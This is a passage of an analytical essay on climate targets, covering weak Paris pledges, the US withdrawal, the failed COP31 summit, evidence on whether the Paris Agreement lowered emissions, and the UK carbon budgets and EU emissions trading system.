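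Some targets are so lax that a country can meet them without doing anything new. Türkiye has promised to limit its emissions to 643 million tonnes in 2035. It emitted 611 million in 2025, by the European Commission's figures, so it could emit 5% more and still keep its promise. The comparison is approximate because the 2025 figure leaves out forests and land use. The Turkish government presents the target as a cut of 466 million tonnes, measured from the 1,109 million tonnes it says the country would emit in 2035 without further measures.

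UNEP instead compares the target with Türkiye's existing policies, which it expects to bring emissions about 20% below the target, according to Ekonomim's *İklim zirvesi öncesi dikkat çeken tablo* (2026). That would be about 515 million tonnes, compared with the target of 643 million. By Downs and his co-authors' measure, the depth of this promise is roughly minus 130 million tonnes, so the government could scrap some of its present climate policies and still comply. UNEP judges that Russia's target has the same defect.

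China's pledge is more arguable. China promised to cut its emissions by 7–10% by 2035 from a peak whose level it did not specify. Analysts consider this easily achievable, according to The Nation Thailand's *UN warns world failing to curb global warming* (2025). But a promise to cut total emissions commits China to more than a carbon intensity target would, since an intensity target limits only emissions per unit of economic output. India will probably meet its 2030 intensity target even though UNEP expects its total emissions to rise.

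UNEP finds that only six G20 members will probably meet their unconditional 2030 targets under current policies: China, India, Indonesia, Russia, South Africa and Türkiye. The European Union, Britain and Japan are not among them. This doesn't mean that Russia has a more effective climate policy than Britain. The countries on track resemble the invented Country A because, as Rogelj notes, they typically chose targets that allow much higher emissions than current trends would produce.

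A government that expects to miss its target may still have done more because of it, like Country B, or it may have announced the target with no intention of acting on it. UNEP's figures cannot distinguish these cases because they compare policies with promises, not with what the government would have done without a promise. They do show that governments have an incentive to promise cautiously, since falling short of an ambitious target brings bad headlines, while meeting a modest one lets a government call itself compliant.

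### When the United States left

The United States began withdrawing from the Paris Agreement in January 2025, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. It had also left in 2020 and rejoined in 2021. Under President Biden, it had pledged to cut emissions to at least 61% below the 2005 level by 2035. When UNEP published its 2025 report, the country had cut them by only 17%. The second withdrawal ended the pledge, and UNEP removed it from the global total.

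This made the implementation gap appear to narrow, but UNEP attributes most of the change to its accounting. With no American pledge to count, it used the emissions it expects under current American policies. The United States therefore contributes the same amount to the pledged total as to the current-policy total, and adds nothing to the gap between them.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that current policies lead to emissions of 6 GtCO2e a year in the United States and 50 in the rest of the world, while the pledges promise 4 and 47. Policies then add up to 56 and pledges to 51, so the implementation gap is 5. If the United States drops its pledge, its figure in the pledge total rises from 4 to the 6 expected under current policies. Pledges now add up to 53, and the implementation gap shrinks to 3 even though no country has passed a law or closed a power station. The emissions gap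 grows by 2, because the remaining pledges leave the world further from the goal.

The invented 2 is about the right size. In 2025 UNEP calculated that the other countries would have to cut another 2 billion tonnes a year to make up for American emissions, according to an Associated Press report in Carrier Management (2025). The abstract of UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) projects warming of 2.3–2.5°C with all pledges and 2.8°C under current policies. A year later the projection under current policies was still 2.8°C, but the one with all pledges had risen to 2.6°C, so the gap between them had narrowed only because the pledges had got weaker. UNEP attributes the rise to the American withdrawal and to upward revisions of past emissions. The secretariat's forecast of the drop in emissions by 2035 also shrank, from 10% in its 2025 count to 6% in its 2026 count. The 2025 count still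 included the Biden pledge, as bne IntelliNews' *UN forecasts 10% drop in emissions by 2035* pointed out.

American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, by far the largest increase of any country, as demand for electricity grew and power companies burned more coal. Congress has repealed most of the climate measures in the 2022 Inflation Reduction Act, and the administration has rolled back standards for power plants and vehicles, though opponents are challenging many of these moves in court. UNEP now expects American emissions in 2030 to be almost 0.9 GtCO2e higher than under the previous administration's policies, according to Common Dreams' *UN Report Shows How Killing Progress on Climate Pollution* (2026).

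The same government wanted both to leave the treaty and to burn more coal, and it could have repealed the subsidies while remaining a party, so leaving did not cause all of this. The episode mainly shows how little the pledge protected climate policies. UNEP's review of more than 220 policy evaluations found that electricity-sector policies lowered emissions by an average of 9% relative to what would have happened without them, and that carbon taxes and emissions trading lowered them by 5–13%. Such policies are the main way a pledge can affect emissions. Once an American government wanted to remove them, the promise to other countries gave it no reason to keep them except embarrassment, and it evidently felt little. It told UNEP that it "does not endorse or agree with" the 2026 report's analysis, according to Scripps News' *UN report calls out US emissions* (2026).

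Canada had a financial reason to leave Kyoto, since leaving meant it didn't have to cover its shortfall. The United States, the second-largest emitter, faced no penalty for missing its Paris pledge and left anyway. The absence of penalties may remove one reason to leave a treaty, but it was not enough to keep the United States in the Paris Agreement.

Nearly all the G20 submitted 2035 targets during or after the American withdrawal. The other parties did not abandon their pledges in response, although strict reciprocity might predict that they would. This is only modest evidence for the Paris design, because a country with an undemanding target gives up little by staying in.

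### Antalya

The parties did not use COP31, the annual UN climate summit, which Türkiye hosted in Antalya from 9 to 22 November 2026, to respond to the widening gap. The Turkish and Australian organisers proposed an overall political agreement, the Antalya Pact, but such texts need consensus, and the parties did not reach it even after two extra days of talks. It was the first UN climate summit to end this way since Copenhagen in 2009, according to Olive Oil Times' *COP31 Ends Without Climate Agreement as Divisions Deepen Over Fossil Fuels*. The United States did not attend.

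The draft reaffirmed the 1.5°C goal and acknowledged that warming would exceed it, but it did not mention fossil fuels, which the same parties had agreed to move away from in Dubai three years earlier. The EU, Britain, Norway, Panama and several island states refused to accept it. The EU also complained that the text did not address the implementation gap, according to Down To Earth's *COP31 ends with no major deal*. Russia and a group of 22 Arab countries led by Saudi Arabia were the main opponents of any call to phase out fossil fuels. People in the Turkish presidency gave a different account of the final hours. They said Saudi Arabia had accepted a reference to fossil fuels based on earlier decisions, and the EU then objected over trade (Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*).

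The Mitigation Work Programme, the part of the talks that dealt most directly with cutting emissions, also ended without a decision. Saudi Arabia and Russia objected to the draft, according to a statement by the Centre for Science and Environment, an Indian think tank, in Down To Earth's *Fractured outcome at COP31 as rich nations block progress on key issues* (2026). The parties did agree on 36 other agenda items, including rules for carbon markets and a work programme on finance.

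None of this changed any country's legal position. The temperature goal is in the treaty, and the pledges stand whether or not a summit endorses them. The EU's refusal can be seen as a defence of the earlier commitments, since the alternative was a consensus text that left out the Dubai promise on fossil fuels. But because no one can enforce a Paris pledge, the process depends on governments pressing one another to do more, mainly at the summit. In Antalya, a month after UNEP declared the old 1.5°C path closed, governments could not agree on a joint request for stronger pledges. They will take up the unresolved work in Addis Ababa in November 2027, a year before the next stocktake is due.

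## Whether the Paris Agreement lowered emissions

Simon Stiell, the head of the UN climate secretariat, said at the opening of the COP30 summit in November 2025 that the world would be heading for up to 5°C of warming without the Paris Agreement, and that the agreement had brought this below 3°C. *Reassessing the World's Climate Victories* (Pielke, 2025) quotes his speech and a CNN report that made a similar claim starting from 4°C. *The Paris Agreement is working* (Climate Analytics, 2025) makes a more modest claim, putting projected warming at 2.6–2.7°C, about a degree less than forecasters expected before the agreement.

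In all of these claims, the agreement's supposed effect is the difference between two forecasts. Actual emissions are higher than in 2015, so if the agreement lowered them, it did so only relative to what would otherwise have happened.

### Which forecast to start from

Forecasters disagree much less about where the world is heading now than about where it was heading before Paris. IIASA, a research institute in Austria, gives the earlier figure as 3–3.5°C in its summary of UNEP's 2025 report. The statisticians Jitong Jiang, Skylar Shi and Adrian Raftery (2025) put it at only 2.6°C, according to an explainer from the Royal Statistical Society, RSS's *Did the Paris Climate Agreement work?*

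| Source | Forecast before Paris | Recent forecast | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiell | up to 5°C | below 3°C | about 2°C |
| Climate Analytics | about 3.6–3.7°C | 2.6–2.7°C | about 1°C |
| IIASA, with UNEP's current-policy figure | 3–3.5°C | 2.8°C | 0.2–0.7°C |
| Jiang, Shi and Raftery | 2.6°C | 2.4°C | 0.2°C |

Pielke, a political scientist writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argues that the large falls mostly correct a mistake. The secretariat's graph takes its pre-Paris path from a family of scenarios that modellers began to develop in 2005. In 2017 Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi pointed out that these scenarios assumed ever-rising coal use per person, which did not fit how energy systems were changing. In 2020 Pielke, Ritchie and others compared the scenarios with the record and found actual emissions far below the coal-heavy paths. The Paris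 Agreement cannot have prevented those extra emissions if the world was never going to burn that much coal.

One reply is that a forecast can fail because people acted on it. If governments cancelled coal plants after 2015, the old scenarios would look wrong today even if they were reasonable when modellers wrote them. Pielke's chronology is partly consistent with this, since he says the case against the scenarios was debatable in 2017 and undeniable only by 2020. But the agreement would have had to prevent an enormous amount of coal use within five years, which seems unlikely because it has no penalties and most of its pledges were for 2030.

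A better reply is that the one-degree claim doesn't depend on the extreme scenarios, because it implies a starting point of about 3.6–3.7°C, below the 4–5°C that Pielke attacks. That figure is still a forecast, and forecasts can change even when behaviour doesn't. Between its 2024 and 2025 reports, UNEP lowered its projection of warming if countries keep all their pledges from 2.6–2.8°C to 2.3–2.5°C. Changes in UNEP's methods accounted for 0.1°C of that fall, or a third.

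Igini (2025) reports in *Countries' Climate Pledges Put World on Track for 12% Reduction in Emissions* that without the Paris Agreement, emissions in 2035 would have been 20–48% above their 2019 level. Under the pledges of November 2025, they would be 12% below that level. This compares a forecast with promises about a future year.

### Emissions before and after 2015

Emissions records don't depend on disputed forecasts. In *'Brakes slammed'*, Stone reports an analysis by the Energy and Climate Intelligence Unit (ECIU), a British non-profit, which found that global carbon emissions grew by 18.4% in the decade to 2015 and by only 1.17% after the Paris summit. The first figure is about 1.7% a year. The second is harder to use, because ECIU also gives the growth rate since Paris as 0.32% a year, or more than 3% over a decade. The two figures presumably cover different years or different sources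 of emissions. UNEP's rate for the past decade, which covers all greenhouse gases, is even higher, at about 0.8% a year.

Even at 0.8% a year, the growth of emissions has slowed. Ten years of growth at the earlier rate of 1.7% would have raised emissions by 18%. Ten years at 0.8% raises them by 8%, which would leave them roughly 8% below the old trend. This comparison is loose because the 1.7% rate covers only carbon emissions, and the two rates do not show what caused the slowdown.

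Before-and-after comparisons also depend on which years count as "before". Carbon Brief reports that emissions grew by 2.3% in 2024, more than four times the average annual rate of the 2010s. That average must therefore have been below 0.6%, lower than the 0.8% for the past decade. The 2010s are a poor baseline for arguing that growth has sped up since Paris, because several of those years came after the agreement, but their low average suggests that part of the slowdown happened before December 2015.

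The measured growth rate also depends on the end date. The pandemic lowered emissions in 2020. In 2024, land-use change produced 53% of the increase in emissions, according to Health Policy Watch, largely because of wildfires and land clearing during an El Niño. An analyst who stopped at 2023 would get a lower growth rate under the same climate policies.

### Carbon intensity and economic growth

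Jiang, Shi and Raftery also compare the years after Paris with the earlier trend, but they model population, GDP per person and carbon intensity separately for every country, using data from 1960 onwards. Multiplying these three factors gives a country's carbon emissions.

Their model is hierarchical, so where a country's own records are thin or unreliable, its estimate draws more on the pattern in other countries. The model is also Bayesian, so it begins with a range of plausible values for each parameter and revises that range as data come in. It produces a set of possible futures, each with a probability. The researchers then convert emissions into temperature, using the near-linear relationship between warming and the total carbon dioxide people have emitted. They made one forecast from data up to 2015 and another from data up to 2024.

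According to the University of Washington, carbon intensity fell by 3.1% a year after 2015, compared with 1.1% a year before. The pledges implied a fall of about 4% a year, so countries came fairly close. But total emissions still rose by almost 1% a year, because the world economy grew faster than its carbon intensity fell. China's emissions rose even though it lowered its carbon intensity by 36%.

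*Did the Paris Climate Agreement Work?*, Raftery's own account, puts growth in GDP per person at 4% a year. That figure looks more like growth in total GDP. Subtracting the 3.1% fall in intensity from 4% leaves 0.9%, which is about how fast emissions grew. If the 4% were per person, adding population growth would make the result too high.

With the newer data, the median forecast for warming by 2100 falls from 2.6°C to 2.4°C, with a 90% range of 1.7–3.2°C. The chance of exceeding 3°C drops from 26% to 9%, but the chance of staying below 2°C is only 17%. Annual emissions in the forecast now fall by 64% by the end of the century instead of staying roughly flat. The temperature forecast changes much less because warming depends on cumulative carbon emissions, which the rate in the final year barely affects.

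Raftery's account gives the earlier forecast as 2.8°C, which would make the fall twice as large. It also gives a 5% chance of staying below 2°C based on the earlier data, and the university's press release compares that 5% with the new 17%. Both earlier numbers come from a 2021 article that used an older version of the model, so the RSS figure of 2.6°C is the better starting point.

If every country kept its original pledge and went on improving at the same rate after 2030, forecast warming would be 2.1°C, with a 34% chance of staying below 2°C. If every country except the United States did so, it would be 2.2°C, with a 27% chance. The second forecast may be too low, because it assumes American emissions follow their current trend, and the present government wants the country to burn more fossil fuel.

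Raftery has made differing statements about whether the Paris Agreement caused the improvement in carbon intensity. In his own account, he writes that the researchers "can't claim for sure" that it did, but in the university's press release he says the agreement "did work in reducing at least carbon intensity". The study supports the first statement. It compares the years after 2015 with a continuation of the trend since 1960, so anything new that lowered carbon intensity after 2015 would look like an effect of the agreement.

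The improvement disappears when the comparison starts in a later year. Pielke compares the eight years before Paris with the eight years after and finds no change in how fast emissions per unit of GDP fell. The decline sped up most in the United Arab Emirates, Brazil and Saudi Arabia, but it slowed in China, Russia and Indonesia, which more than offset those gains. Both findings can be true if emissions per unit of GDP fell slowly for several decades and then faster from some time before 2008, because a 55-year average would hide that change.

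Pielke's shorter window is the better test of Paris in particular, because it shows whether anything changed around 2015. It is a poor test of climate targets in general, because the Kyoto limits began to apply in 2008 and his "before" period already includes whatever effect they had.

The two sides also disagree about how fast carbon intensity is falling, which Pielke puts at about 2% a year. Part of the difference probably comes from how each measures the economy. If emissions grew by 0.9% a year, a 2% fall in intensity implies economic growth of about 3%, while a 3.1% fall implies growth of 4%. The higher growth figure makes both the fall in intensity and the growth that offset it look larger by the same amount, without changing how much carbon dioxide the world emitted.

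The estimated effect depends heavily on the baseline, and under Pielke's it is zero. If Paris caused the whole change from 1.1% to 3.1% a year, emissions in 2024 were about 17% lower than they would have been without the agreement.

### Countries with and without a target

Comparing countries avoids part of this problem, since worldwide changes affect those with and without targets alike. A difference-in-differences analysis published in 2024 used data for 2011–2022 to compare 123 countries that had put a carbon reduction target in their pledge with 40 that had not. After controlling for income, education, inequality and the make-up of each economy, it estimated that adopting a target was associated with 0.0128 kg less carbon dioxide per dollar of GDP. For a country that emits 0.3 kg per dollar, that would be a reduction of about 4%.

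The estimate is significant only at the 10% level. If targets had no effect, chance alone would still produce a result at least this large up to one time in ten, and economists usually look for one in twenty or less. There is stronger statistical evidence that countries with more demanding targets lowered their intensity more, but the difference is small. A country that promised to lower its intensity by 0.01 kg a year would, on this estimate, end up 0.0023 kg lower on average, less than a quarter of one year's promised cut. Governments may also have promised more because they expected their intensity to fall.

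The outcome measured here is carbon intensity, not emissions. If the countries with targets happened to have faster-growing service industries after 2016, their carbon intensity would have fallen more than other countries' even without any cut in emissions. Controls for income and economic structure reduce this risk but cannot remove it.

A bigger weakness is that 108 of the 123 countries adopted their targets in 2016 or 2017, so the analysis in effect tests whether the two groups diverged after 2016, for whatever reason. Their earlier trends were parallel, which is reassuring, but the data begin only in 2011. The comparison group is also unusual, because nearly every country joined the Paris Agreement and those still without a target in 2022 were exceptions.

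It is also unclear how the targets would have worked. The analysis found that the part of the effect running through renewable capacity, the obvious route, was indistinguishable from zero. Countries may have improved their energy efficiency instead. The proposed explanation, that education helps a society rally behind a target, is a guess. Overall, there is weak evidence for a small effect on intensity, and weaker evidence for an effect on emissions.

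### What officials and experts believe

In its survey, the OECD asked people to imagine a world without the Paris Agreement. It received 70 responses from governments, covering 64 countries, and 178 from other experts, 79% of them from academia. The government respondents assessed their own countries, while the other experts assessed the whole world.

Respondents chose among six levels of agreement with each statement. The OECD scored each answer from 0 for "strongly disagree" to 100 for "strongly agree", with 60 for "somewhat agree" and 80 for "agree", and then averaged the scores. An average score of 70 therefore doesn't mean that 70% of respondents agreed.

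| Statement | 2015 | 2024 | 2024 without Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments: cutting emissions is a priority in our country | 66 | 84 | 51 |
| Governments: our policies are stringent | 46 | 70 | 41 |
| Other experts: cutting emissions is an international priority | 63 | 65 | 45 |
| Other experts: policies are stringent internationally | 36 | 52 | 32 |

In every row, the score without Paris is lower than the score for 2015, so respondents evidently believe that climate policy would have gone backwards without the agreement. Yet the non-government experts also think policy had advanced a long way before Paris, with the score for international priority rising from 35 in 2000 to 63 in 2015. A failed summit in Paris might have discouraged governments enough to reverse that progress. But the survey did not specify what would have happened instead of the agreement, so some respondents may have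 pictured the talks collapsing while others pictured a different treaty.

A separate set of questions asked about a world in which the Kyoto Protocol had remained the main agreement. The OECD reports average scores of 76–79 for the statement that national targets are stronger because of Paris, and 68–76 for the statement that emissions are lower. Respondents were therefore somewhat less sure about emissions than about targets. The scores don't measure how much respondents thought Paris cut emissions, since an official who thought the cut was half a per cent and one who thought it was 15% could both tick "agree".

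Many of the respondents were judging their own work. Most of the government replies were institutional, and the OECD collected them mainly through countries' delegations. A ministry has a reason to report that climate is a priority and that the treaty it helped negotiate was worthwhile. The OECD also encouraged the experts it invited to share the survey with colleagues, which tends to bring in people who think alike. It also says that an estimate of the agreement's impact may help protect the agreement from backsliding.

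The answers are still some evidence, because officials are often the only people who know why a cabinet approved one law and shelved another. Some were also willing to be critical, with 19% disagreeing that their own country's policies were stringent. The survey makes it more believable that the Paris Agreement affected what governments discussed and legislated, but it adds little evidence on whether emissions fell as a result.

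### Cheap solar, wind and batteries

Governments may have turned to clean energy simply because it got cheap. The World Resources Institute (WRI), which supports the agreement, writes that China, India, Brazil and Kenya are pressing ahead because they see low-carbon development as central to their growth, not out of any "moral imperative". It reports that clean energy lowered China's emissions by 1% in the first half of 2025 and accounted for a tenth of the country's GDP growth in 2024. A government with that motive would build solar farms even without a pledge.

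Laurence Tubiana, a French diplomat who was one of the agreement's main architects, sees it differently. She credits it with setting off a shift to clean energy that no country can now ignore, as Harvey (2025) reports in *Where Global Emissions Stand, 10 Years After The Paris Climate Agreement*. About a fifth of new cars sold worldwide are now electric, and low-carbon sources make up more than half of the generating capacity in China and India. (Their share of the electricity produced is lower, since solar panels stand idle at night.)

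Tubiana's account fits the timing poorly. Solar panels were already far cheaper in 2015 than in 2005. Germany had guaranteed generous prices for solar power since 2000, and Chinese manufacturers had expanded to supply Germany and other subsidised markets. The Paris Agreement came too late to cause any of that, although earlier targets may have helped. Germany had a Kyoto limit to meet, and in 2009 the EU set its members binding renewable energy targets for 2020. It is hard to establish how much of the early demand came from those targets and how much from industrial policy or worries about imported fuel.

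Targets can lower the price of solar panels and batteries by increasing production, because manufacturers get better at making them as they make more. The price of solar panels has fallen by roughly 20% with each doubling of total production. At that rate, a subsidy that leads to one extra doubling makes panels 20% cheaper for every buyer in the world, and two extra doublings make them 36% cheaper. If a government introduced the subsidy to meet a target, the target caused some of the price drop, so cheaper technology and targets are not fully separate explanations for lower emissions.

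A comparison between countries with and without targets would miss this effect, because both groups can buy the cheaper panels. The effect could be considerable. ECIU's *Paris Agreement at ten* cites an analysis that found China's clean-energy exports in 2024 alone would cut carbon dioxide emissions abroad by 1%.

Cheap technology also leads countries to promise more. In the 163-country analysis, countries that already had more renewable capacity set stronger targets. Like the invented Country A, some of them may have promised little more than they expected cheap wind and solar power to deliver anyway.

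The OECD asked its respondents to divide 100 points among the ways the world might still reach 1.5°C. They gave only 11–12 points to technological progress without policy support, and 61–67 to taxes, regulations and support for green innovation together. These are opinions about the future from people who work in policy, but they fit the history of solar power, where governments paid for early panels while they were still expensive.

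The Paris pledges may have added to demand for technologies that were already getting cheaper, and helped some ministries get laws passed that would otherwise have failed. The evidence is consistent with the agreement having lowered today's emissions by a few per cent or not at all. There is no good evidence that it lowered expected warming by a full degree.

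## Targets in domestic law: the UK carbon budgets and the EU emissions cap

The American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement shows how easily a government can drop a pledge made to other governments. A target in domestic law should be harder to drop, because parliament has to repeal it and until then a court can hold ministers to it. Britain passed such a law in 2008. The European Union had capped emissions from power stations and factories in 2005, and required each one to hold a permit for every tonne it emitted.

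The British law sets a target, while the European system is mainly an instrument. A target limits how much a country may emit but doesn't specify how to stay within the limit. An instrument, such as a tax, a subsidy, an efficiency standard or a permit requirement, changes what people pay or what they may do. A target can reduce emissions only by leading to an instrument or making people expect one.

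### How the Climate Change Act works

The Climate Change Act 2008 sets out a cycle:

1. The Act fixes a target for 2050. Originally this was an 80% cut from the 1990 level, and in 2019 Parliament raised it to net zero.
2. Ministers propose, and Parliament approves, a series of carbon budgets. Each limits the country's total emissions over five years, and ministers must set it about twelve years before it begins.
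3. The Climate Change Committee, an independent body of experts created by the Act, recommends the level of each budget. Ministers may choose a different level but must explain why.
4. Ministers must prepare policies that they believe will meet the budgets, and present them to Parliament.
5. The Committee reports to Parliament every year on progress, and the government has to reply.
6. After each period, the government publishes a final account of whether the country met the budget.

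If the UK misses a budget, the Act requires ministers to explain the failure to Parliament and propose how to make up for the excess in later years, but it does not impose a fine. Campaigners can also ask the High Court to review whether ministers have followed the Act.

Setting budgets so early gives investors time to plan, but it also means relying on forecasts that may turn out to be badly wrong.

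### Three budgets met

The UK has met all three completed budgets, according to the UK Government's *Final statement for the third carbon budget* (2024). The table gives the results in million tonnes of CO2 equivalent.

| Period | Budget | Counted emissions | Surplus | Main reasons for the surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–12 | 3,018 | 2,982 | 36 (1%) | Recession, with some help from policy |
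| 2013–17 | 2,782 | 2,398 | 384 (14%) | EU accounting changes and the lasting effects of the recession |
| 2018–22 | 2,544 | 2,153 | 391 (15%) | A tighter EU cap, weak growth and the pandemic |

Ministers set the first budget before anyone knew how deep the recession would be. The economy shrank by 5% in 2009. The Committee on Climate Change's *Meeting Carbon Budgets* (2014) found that emissions fell by 12% between 2007 and 2012, but that without the recession and unusual weather they would have fallen by only about 1% a year. By that estimate, lasting changes account for about 5 of the 12 percentage points. Policy accounts for less than that, because some of the lasting change came from a shift towards less carbon-intensive industries. In 2014 statisticians revised past emissions upwards by about 1%, mainly because of better data on waste. Without the revision, the surplus would have been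 nearly twice as large.

The later surpluses depended heavily on an accounting rule. Until 2020, the budgets counted British plants in the EU's carbon market at the UK's share of the EU cap, whatever the plants emitted. For example, if that share was 100 million tonnes and the plants emitted 80, the government added 20 to the national account to bring their total to 100, because plants abroad could use the spare permits. If British plants emitted 120, it subtracted 20, because they must have bought permits from abroad or used ones they had saved.

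Closing a British coal plant therefore did nothing to help the government meet its budget in those years, even though it lowered the country's emissions. When the UK's share of the EU cap turned out smaller than expected, the emissions counted against the budget fell without any action in Britain. *UK emissions could rise by 15% if government uses 'surplus' to weaken climate goal* (Gabbatiss, 2024) reports that the Committee attributed roughly half of the third budget's surplus to a tighter cap than expected, and most of the rest to low growth and the pandemic. That leaves less than 100 million tonnes for everything else, including policies that did better than planned.

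The Committee's chairman, Deben, was blunter about the second budget in *Carry-forward of surplus emissions*, writing that its surplus was "not due to policy". Policy may still have cut emissions, because the budgets already allowed for some cuts from policy and the surplus measures only how far emissions fell below what the Committee and ministers had expected. The budgets were also loose because the people who set them had expected higher emissions to begin with.

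UK emissions in 2025 were half their 1990 level, according to the Climate Change Committee's *Progress in reducing emissions* (2026). Coal's decline accounted for much of the fall, and electricity supply produced almost half of the reduction since 2008. The Committee's figures imply that emissions fell by roughly 1% a year between 1990 and 2007 and by nearly 3% a year since then. The difference between these rates does not isolate the Act's effect, because it also reflects the recession, the pandemic, cheap solar panels and EU rules that started after 2007.

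The Act lets ministers carry a surplus from one budget into the next, which loosens the later budget. In 2019 the government carried 88 million tonnes into the third budget against the Committee's advice, then confirmed that it would not use them, according to the Climate Change Committee's *Future emissions targets must not be loosened* (2024). Carrying forward the whole surplus from the third budget would have let emissions rise by about 15% from their 2022 level. Ministers chose not to, but they gave up little because they already expected to meet the fourth budget easily.

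None of this shows that the early budgets constrained anyone. The UK met them comfortably, and no government has yet had to choose between an expensive policy and breaking a carbon budget.

### What the courts could require

Judges have twice found that the government's plans for meeting later budgets did not comply with the Act. Friends of the Earth, ClientEarth and the Good Law Project challenged the 2021 Net Zero Strategy in the High Court. Officials had calculated that the policies they could quantify would deliver about 95% of the cuts needed for the sixth budget, which covers 2033 to 2037. But they had not told the minister how much each policy would contribute, and the government had not told Parliament. In July 2022 the court ruled that without that information the minister could not properly judge whether the plan would work, and it ordered a new report.

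The government published a replacement plan in March 2023, and the same groups challenged it. In May 2024 the court found that the minister had assumed every policy would deliver its full savings, without enough information about the risk that some would not. The government had to write a third plan, which it published in October 2025.

The rulings made ministers show their calculations, but a court reviewing a plan under the Act does not choose the policies. In the third plan, emissions from road transport and buildings are projected to fall more slowly than in the plan the court rejected. The Climate Change Committee attributes this partly to a more realistic account of slow progress so far, and partly to lower ambition, such as reduced support for low-income households to install insulation and electric heating.

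On paper, the government's October 2025 plan meets the legally binding sixth carbon budget but misses the UK's voluntary pledge under the Paris Agreement to cut emissions by at least 68% from the 1990 level by 2030. The Committee judges that policies with at most some risks would deliver a 60% cut by 2030. The plan leaves out about 17% of the further reductions needed to meet the pledge.

This is some evidence that legal force matters, because ministers had to show a court how they would meet the budget but not the pledge. But a plan for the 2030s can also rely on technology that nobody has built, which is hardly an option for 2030. Machines and processes that remove carbon dioxide from the air would provide 17% of the cuts between 2031 and 2037, and the plan gives little detail on how the country would get them. The legal duty may have produced better policy for the 2030s, or only a plan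 that is more complete on paper.

### The seventh budget and the campaign for repeal

In June 2026 the energy secretary, Ed Miliband, proposed a seventh budget of 535 million tonnes for 2038 to 2042, a cut of about 87% from 1990 levels (Miliband, 2026). That averages 107 million tonnes a year, roughly a quarter of what the UK emitted in 2025. The House of Commons approved it on 24 June by 332 votes to 94, according to Argus Media's *UK to set in law GHG cuts of 87pc over 1990-2042* (2026).

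The vote set a tougher limit for a period that begins in twelve years. CIBSE Journal's *MPs approve new target to cut carbon by 87% by 2042* reports that, around the same time, the prime minister announced a cut to the energy department's capital spending to pay for defence. The two decisions don't conflict in law, because the Act doesn't require ministers to spend any particular sum. But voting for a limit that a later government will have to meet is easier than protecting this year's budget for meeting it.

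Only a handful of MPs voted against the Act in 2008. In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal it if her party won a majority at the next election (Ward, 2025, *Badenoch makes false claims in attack on Climate Change Act*). Reform UK, a right-wing party, also promises to drop net-zero policies. A Conservative MP, Andrew Bowie, planned to introduce a bill at the end of summer 2026 to abolish both the Act and the Committee, but the party withdrew it the night before. Heylings, in *The Conservatives have traded conservation for a scorched earth policy*, suggests the reason may have been procedural, because the bill used a procedure for backbenchers and Bowie had just become shadow energy secretary. Heylings is a Liberal Democrat MP who strongly opposes repeal, so her account is not neutral.

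A government with a majority could repeal the Act in an ordinary vote, but it would have to do so openly in Parliament, which takes longer than giving notice of withdrawal from a treaty.

### How a cap becomes a price

The EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS), which the EU created partly to meet its Kyoto limit, places the obligation on the companies that run the plants. Each year the EU issues a limited number of permits, some for free and others at auction. A company must hand over one permit for each tonne its plants emit. If it hands over too few, it pays a fine of €100 for each missing permit, adjusted for inflation, and still owes the permits. A power company that burns coal in Europe can't withdraw from the EU ETS to avoid the fine, as a country could withdraw from Kyoto to escape its penalty.

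Trading determines where the cuts happen. Suppose two plants each emit 100 tonnes, and the authorities give each 80 permits. The first can cut its emissions for €10 a tonne and the second for €50. If each cuts 20 tonnes, the total cost is €1,200. If the first plant cuts 40 tonnes and sells its 20 spare permits to the second, the total cost is €400, and emissions still fall by 40 tonnes. Both owners gain from the trade at any permit price between €10 and €50.

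The system works poorly when there are too many permits. In 2006, official data showed that companies had more permits than they needed, and the price collapsed. It was close to zero by the end of 2007 because companies could not save trial-phase permits for later. The recession then created another large surplus. Even in 2020, according to figures from the think tank Sandbag reported by Energy Monitor, emissions were 26% below that year's cap, partly because of the pandemic.

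Yet permits cost about €24 on average between January 2019 and June 2020, according to the European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2020)740* (2020). Companies can now keep permits for later years, so a permit is worth something today if its owner expects the cap to tighten. Belief in the future target therefore affects the price even in a year when emissions are well below the cap. If companies came to expect politicians to issue extra permits whenever the price rose, the price would fall immediately.

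A cap also complicates other climate policies. When a country closes a coal plant, it frees permits that a plant in another country can use, so total emissions may not change. Economists call this the waterbed effect. The EU has weakened it by withholding permits from auction when the surplus gets too large and cancelling some of them. A coal closure can now lower total emissions, but the amount depends on when the plant closes and when companies learn of the closure.

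### Estimates of what the EU cap achieved

Bayer and Aklin (2020), in *The European Union Emissions Trading System reduced CO2 emissions despite low prices*, found that the system saved more than a billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 2008 and 2016, or 3.8% of the EU's total emissions. They compared emissions in regulated sectors with a statistical estimate of what those sectors would otherwise have emitted. Since the system covered only about half of the EU's emissions, the cut within the regulated sectors would be around 7 or 8%. Many observers had taken the low prices of the system's first decade as a sign that it had failed.

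Aklin (2020) argues that the price alone can't show whether a carbon market works. Permits are cheap when demand for them is low, which could be because factories are idle or because companies have already installed cleaner equipment in anticipation of a tighter cap. This seems right, although a low price also gives companies little reason to do more.

The analysis adjusted for the recession and for other climate policies, Bayer explains in a university press release. A full adjustment is hard at the level of whole sectors, because European governments were subsidising wind and solar power at the same time, and those subsidies lowered emissions mainly from electricity, which the system regulates.

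Studies of individual plants and companies partly avoid this problem by comparing regulated sites with similar ones outside the system, which were often exempt because they were too small. *The joint impact of the European Union emissions trading system on carbon emissions and economic performance* (Dechezleprêtre, Nachtigall and Venmans, 2023) used data from France, the Netherlands, Norway and the UK. It estimated that the system lowered emissions from regulated plants by about 10% between 2005 and 2012, without reducing the profits or employment of the companies that owned them. *Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?* (Colmer, Martin, Muûls and Wagner, 2024) found a reduction of 14–16% among regulated French manufacturers, and no sign that they had cut production or moved their highest-emitting work abroad.

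These estimates are more convincing than the ones for Kyoto, because thousands of plants provide a much better comparison group than a few dozen countries. They do not apply easily to the largest power stations, which have no unregulated equivalents. The lack of leakage may also be due to the low prices and free permits of those years. A price several times higher might cause some factories to move abroad.

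Politicians have been more cautious about extending the system to voters' fuel bills. The EU planned to start a second carbon market, covering road fuel and heating, in 2027, but in late 2025 its governments and Parliament agreed to delay it until 2028.

### Whether the target or the instrument does the work

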